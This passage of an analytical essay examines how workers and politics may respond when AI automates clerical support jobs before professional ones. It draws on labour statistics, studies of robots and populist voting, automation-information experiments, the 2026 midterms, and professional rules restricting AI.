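Most of these figures will come too late if the shortest timelines are right, because AI able to do all white-collar work could exist a year or more before the government publishes its count of jobs for 2028. Monthly figures are rougher but come out sooner. Office and administrative support workers had an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year before but still below the rate for all workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). So most clerks who lose their jobs seem to be finding others, retiring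 or giving up looking. If their rate stayed above the national one for six months, that would suggest clerks were running out of other jobs to move to, which is one of Leicht's two thresholds. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so clerks could reach that threshold before the rate shows it.

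## Who reacts politically, and when

When clerks lose their jobs, they may find other work, retire or stop looking, and politicians may not notice. Lawyers and doctors pay associations to lobby for them. If support jobs are automated first, the first people to lose work are therefore those least able to ask for protection. But professionals can lobby before they have lost any work, and clerks can change how they vote without organising.

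### Clerks and professionals compared

Full-time office and administrative support workers earned a median of $891 a week in 2023, according to BLS, while managers and professionals earned $1,527. Managers and professionals also outnumbered them, 56.1 million to 12.5 million, though the larger group includes teachers and nurses.

Most clerks are women. According to the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR 2026), women are 83 percent of full-time bookkeeping clerks and 54 percent of financial managers. The split between support and core roles does not always follow sex, since women are also 77 percent of medical and health services managers.

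Back-office staff work in every industry, in big cities and small towns, according to *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles* reports a Brookings estimate that about six million American workers are highly exposed to AI and badly placed to find other work. Most of these workers are clerical, and more than 85 percent are women.

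Secretaries are also older than most workers. The Daily Herald reports that 34 percent are 55 or over, compared with 23 percent of the workforce. Older people vote more, which should give secretaries some influence in elections, but their age also lets employers shrink the occupation by waiting for people to retire.

Few clerks in private offices have a union. In 2025, 10.0 percent of American employees belonged to one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which include law and accounting firms, and 0.8 percent in finance. Membership varied far more by type of employer (32.9 percent in government, 5.9 percent in the private sector) than by sex (9.6 percent for women, 10.4 percent for men). A secretary at a public school may well have a union that can negotiate over AI, but a secretary at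 a law firm almost certainly doesn't.

Most lawyers at that firm have no union either, but they have a bar association. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Webb, an economist, says doctors' and lawyers' associations are effectively unions, because they set professional standards and influence how many people qualify each year. He expects them to succeed for a long time in slowing changes that would hurt their members. Paralegals have associations too, but those don't decide who may do the work.

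### Where displaced clerks go

How angry displaced clerks become probably depends on the jobs they find next. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied Americans in jobs highly exposed to AI who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. They used official projections to classify occupations as growing, stable or declining. Of the people who left a declining occupation, 38 percent went into another declining one and about 28 percent into a growing one.

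Song and colleagues describe this as a "mobility trap". Such workers chose another declining occupation about 1.4 times as often as a growing one. Song and colleagues overstate this when they say the workers are 5.2 times more likely to do so, because 5.2 is an odds ratio, measured against the choices of people who leave stable occupations and adjusted for the size of each occupation.

The evidence on pay is more worrying. Song and colleagues studied moves between occupations by white workers aged 35 to 56 with only a high school diploma. They estimated that 43 percent of moves from a declining occupation to a growing one led to an occupation with median pay at least 5 percent higher, compared with 30 percent of moves between two declining occupations. These figures probably overstate the prospects of displaced clerks as a whole, because they cover only people who found another job.

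Kelly Norton, an executive assistant in Las Vegas, once earned a six-figure salary. The Irish Times reports that Norton has spent months applying for ten jobs a day, most of them at about half that pay. In the same article, a recruiter describes former legal assistants returning to their old industry as paralegals. If Levanon is right that paralegals come next, the number of those jobs will soon shrink too.

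Clerical workers adapted better to earlier software. According to The Star, many women responded to the loss of secretarial jobs in the 1980s and 1990s by going to college and moving into fields such as accounting and human resources. A 58-year-old secretary has little reason to start a degree, and some of the jobs those graduates moved into are now also exposed to AI.

### Robots and the vote

Most research on automation and voting concerns factory robots. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They gave each local labour market $j$ an exposure score

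$$E_j = \sum_i l_{ij}\,\Delta R_i$$

where $l_{ij}$ is the share of the area's workers in industry $i$, and $\Delta R_i$ is the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015. If a tenth of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers nationwide added 20 robots per thousand workers, cars add 2 to its score.

They then compared the scores with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The last column compares a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th:

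| Method | Extra Republican share per point of exposure | Gap between high- and low-exposure counties |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| All adjustments, comparing counties within a state | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| The same, with each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| The same, with European robot adoption added to the instrument | 6.8 points, could be chance | 4.5 points |

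The last row is uninformative, because European robot adoption barely predicts American exposure after the adjustments. The other rows suggest an effect of about a point or less, in an election where the average county swung 5.9 points towards the Republicans.

Frey and colleagues also calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had hardly grown in the years before the election. Using the estimate in the third row, they find that she would have taken Pennsylvania by 0.01 percent of the vote, roughly 600 votes. If their results are scaled down to the estimate in the second row, Clinton gains only Michigan and Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes. So there is decent evidence that robots helped Trump, but only weak evidence that they decided the election. County figures also can't show whether the people who lost factory jobs changed their votes or their neighbours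 did.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig looked more closely at individual voters in a 2021 study of western Europe, summarised by Bocconi University, where all three teach. Using surveys from the late 1990s to 2016, they estimated each person's exposure to robots from their education, their personal characteristics, the mix of jobs in their region before robots spread, and the pace of robot adoption in their country. The earlier mix of jobs matters because a worker who has already lost a factory job and now drives a van would otherwise look unexposed.

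People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. This is a large effect, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. In the most divided regions, such as northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

### Workers who keep a shrinking job

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) examined how people react when their occupation shrinks slowly, as clerks usually experience, a question neither robot study answers. It followed individual voters in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years. Its subjects were routine workers in offices and factories, who make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies. Many of them keep their jobs until they retire, and the occupations shrink mainly because more people leave them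 and fewer enter.

Workers who stay in routine work differ from those who leave in other ways that affect their votes, so comparing the groups directly would mislead. Kurer corrects for this with weights. Roughly speaking, a worker who had a 20 percent chance of leaving routine work, and left, counts five times, while one who left with an 80 percent chance counts 1.25 times. The weights make the groups comparable only on what the surveys recorded.

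Kurer found that a sense of falling behind other people, rather than unemployment or hardship, drove support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. Workers who lost their jobs tended to respond with economic demands. In an earlier version of the paper, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once voters left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, describes a similar pattern, in which people who are just about managing turn to the radical right and people in real hardship lose interest in politics.

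Gradual job losses may still have political effects. If a firm never dismisses a secretary but stops replacing those who retire, nobody becomes unemployed, yet every remaining secretary spends years in the situation that Kurer associates with populist voting.

### Telling people about automation

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three experiments in which people learned how much automation threatens jobs. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), this did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation or change their opposition to globalisation. Their views on immigration did not change either, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

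In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but had no meaningful effect on their support for retraining or other government help.

Other experiments did find an effect. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a research column reposted by Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had British adults use generative AI. Participants liked the technology more afterward and felt no more at risk, but they supported progressive social policy more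 than the comparison group did.

The largest of these studies helps explain the disagreement. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading an invented pessimistic speech about automation and AI raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But support for particular policies changed much less predictably, and the optimistic speech slightly raised support for redistribution. People seem to want politicians to do something about AI without having settled on what, so an experiment that measures support for specific programmes may easily show no effect.

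People who wanted action also rarely took any. About 43 percent of the respondents said they would sign a real online petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did. An optimistic or balanced speech made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think parties had said so little about AI because raising it won them few active supporters.

### From the factory to the office

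The best evidence that the robot findings apply to office work is *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?*, which uses survey data from 26 European countries. People in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right, apparently because they blamed migration and trusted politicians less. The surveys were taken between 2016 and 2022, so hardly any respondents had used ChatGPT. The result may reflect the effects of earlier software, or the kind of people who hold such jobs, more than the effects of AI.

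Misplaced blame makes political reactions to automation hard to identify. *Misattributed blame* argues that workers whose jobs are threatened by automation often blame globalisation and then demand policies that do little for them. Zhang's experiments suggest that information does not easily correct this. A clerk whose office is shrinking because of AI might therefore vote for a party that promises to cut immigration, and a poll about AI would miss the connection.

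The biggest difference between factories and offices is geography. Webb points out that job losses do lasting damage when they are concentrated. After a large plant closes, its workers usually find other jobs, but often at wages about 25 percent lower, and many cannot sell their homes and leave. The country's 18.8 million office support jobs, if spread evenly over 435 congressional districts, would come to about 43,000 in each. If they fell by 5 percent a year, each district would lose about 2,200 a year. If a tenth of the workers left the occupation every year, as paralegals do, employers could make the whole cut by replacing only half of those who left. Closing a factory with 2,200 workers would remove as many jobs in one day, and people across the district would hear about it.

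The workers also differ, because the robot studies mostly concern male-dominated industries, and in Europe women have generally voted for the radical right less often than men. Kurer's routine workers include clerks, so the finding about status probably carries over to support roles, but a different party may benefit.

### Three predictions

There are at least three views about who will react first, and they lead us to expect different things by now.

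| Prediction | Reasoning | What we should see in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet losses | Employers leave posts unfilled, so few people are dismissed and there is little protest until professionals lose work | Widespread worry, but no organised protest by clerks |
| Early backlash | Clerks are numerous, and those who remain see their jobs lose standing | Clerks change their votes, or parties and unions take up their cause |
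| Professionals first | Professional bodies can change the rules before their members lose work | New limits on AI in core tasks while professional jobs are still growing |

Webb's account of attrition fits the first view. In it, older workers stay, young people choose other occupations, and the occupation shrinks without much displacement. Molly Kinder, formerly of Brookings, is closer to the second view. She fears that AI will do to women without degrees what the loss of factories did to men without them. Webb's view of the medical and legal lobbies supports the third.

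In a variant of the first view, professionals react loudly once they are affected. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now helps lead a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, told NBC News that white-collar workers "vote, donate and live in swing districts", so pressure will build quickly (*Politicians are starting to pay a lot more attention to the plight*). The British pollster Focaldata predicts that a white-collar revolt will start in wealthy places like Highgate in London, as well as in Clacton, the seaside town that elected Nigel Farage.

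### The 2026 elections

American clerical employment has been falling for about three years without producing a visible protest movement, though worry is widespread. According to Political Bytes' *Politicians are starting to pay a lot more attention* (2026), 63 percent of American adults in an Economist/YouGov poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about twice the share who expected the same of the internet in 1999.

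Politicians also noticed professionals before clerks. By March 2026, the Republican governor Ron DeSantis, the left-wing independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna were all courting voters worried about white-collar jobs. Political Bytes reports that Gina Raimondo found it "harder to feel bad" for well-paid office workers, but expected that to change if law firms stopped hiring lawyers. She used lawyers as her example even though their numbers are still growing, while the number of customer service staff has fallen by hundreds of thousands. This fits the quiet-losses view quite well.

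The November midterms were weaker evidence of a political reaction. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, as well as on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

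Those ballot measures were the clearest voter revolt against AI. On the same day, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, and nearly all the results went against the industry, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire (2026). Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution (Capital B, 2026). Some of these voters may also have feared for their jobs, but the two motives can't be separated in the results, so the votes can't be counted as a backlash against job losses.

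The ballot measures do suggest why the loss of clerical jobs causes so little political reaction. A data centre has a known location and owner, and residents in these places could vote on it, but nobody votes on whether an insurance company replaces the claims clerks who retire this year.

### Professionals write the rules

The third prediction has the most direct evidence. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which the state's medical association sponsored, took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and leaves that decision to a doctor or another licensed professional. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with the support of the state's social workers' association.

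The Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed people but explicitly allows them to use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. It therefore protects therapists but not their receptionists. Lawmakers had good reasons besides protecting jobs, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in crisis. Still, if more professions win rules like these, the lag between job losses in support roles and in core roles will grow.

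Professionals without a licence have had to use other means, such as strikes. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that does not recognise AI as a writer and stops studios from making writers use it. Unions can win limits on AI, but the screenwriters' union represents people in a core role whom the studios could not yet replace. Secretaries at a company that already has scheduling software and AI note-takers would have much less bargaining power.

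Mathematicians have neither a licence nor a strong union. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objects to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, on the grounds that solving them is only a stand-in for understanding. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), thousands of mathematicians have also signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for human beings. Fields medallists are among the mathematicians least likely to need to worry about their salaries, so this looks like a dispute more over purpose and credit than over jobs. It shows a core profession objecting publicly while its members still have work.

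Associations may not protect everyone in a profession equally. Licensing rules don't set how many associates a firm must hire, and senior lawyers may even gain if AI replaces beginners. Beginners are also poorly organised, as only 4.7 percent of workers aged 16 to 24 belong to a union. The first professionals to lose work could therefore have as little political protection as clerks.

### Politics in two phases

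If core jobs are automated a few years after support jobs, the early political reaction will shape what governments can do later. Leicht argues that even mild disruption in the first phase, when most displaced workers still find jobs, could let populists take over the debate. By the second phase, parties will have taken positions that are hard to change.

Leicht also expects that people who warn about mass unemployment will seem wrong just before their proposals are needed most, because employment will be stable and new jobs will appear during the first phase. Leicht suggests telling policymakers now to expect two phases and collecting much better data on how companies use AI to automate work.

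For the first phase, Leicht recommends ordinary measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. Kurer's findings cast doubt on whether that would calm voters. Wage insurance would help Kelly Norton, who lost a well-paid job, but would pay nothing to a secretary who has the same job and salary but feels that the work is valued less each year. An article published by the LSE similarly argues that no obvious policy can restore the esteem that routine workers' jobs used to have. Wage insurance may still be worth having because it reduces hardship, even if it wins few votes back from populists.

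Waiting could also weaken workers' bargaining power. Leicht notes that part of people's political influence comes from their ability to withdraw their labour, and they lose this leverage when an employer can run the office without them. Support workers would lose it before professionals, who would still have time to use theirs. This is another reason to expect professionals to press for rules early.

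The length of the lag determines how many elections take place between the automation of support jobs and core jobs. If support jobs are automated in 2026 and core jobs in 2033, as in the slower case of the lag model, Americans will vote for president twice while clerks are losing work and most experienced professionals are not. If core jobs are automated in 2030, Americans will vote once in that period.
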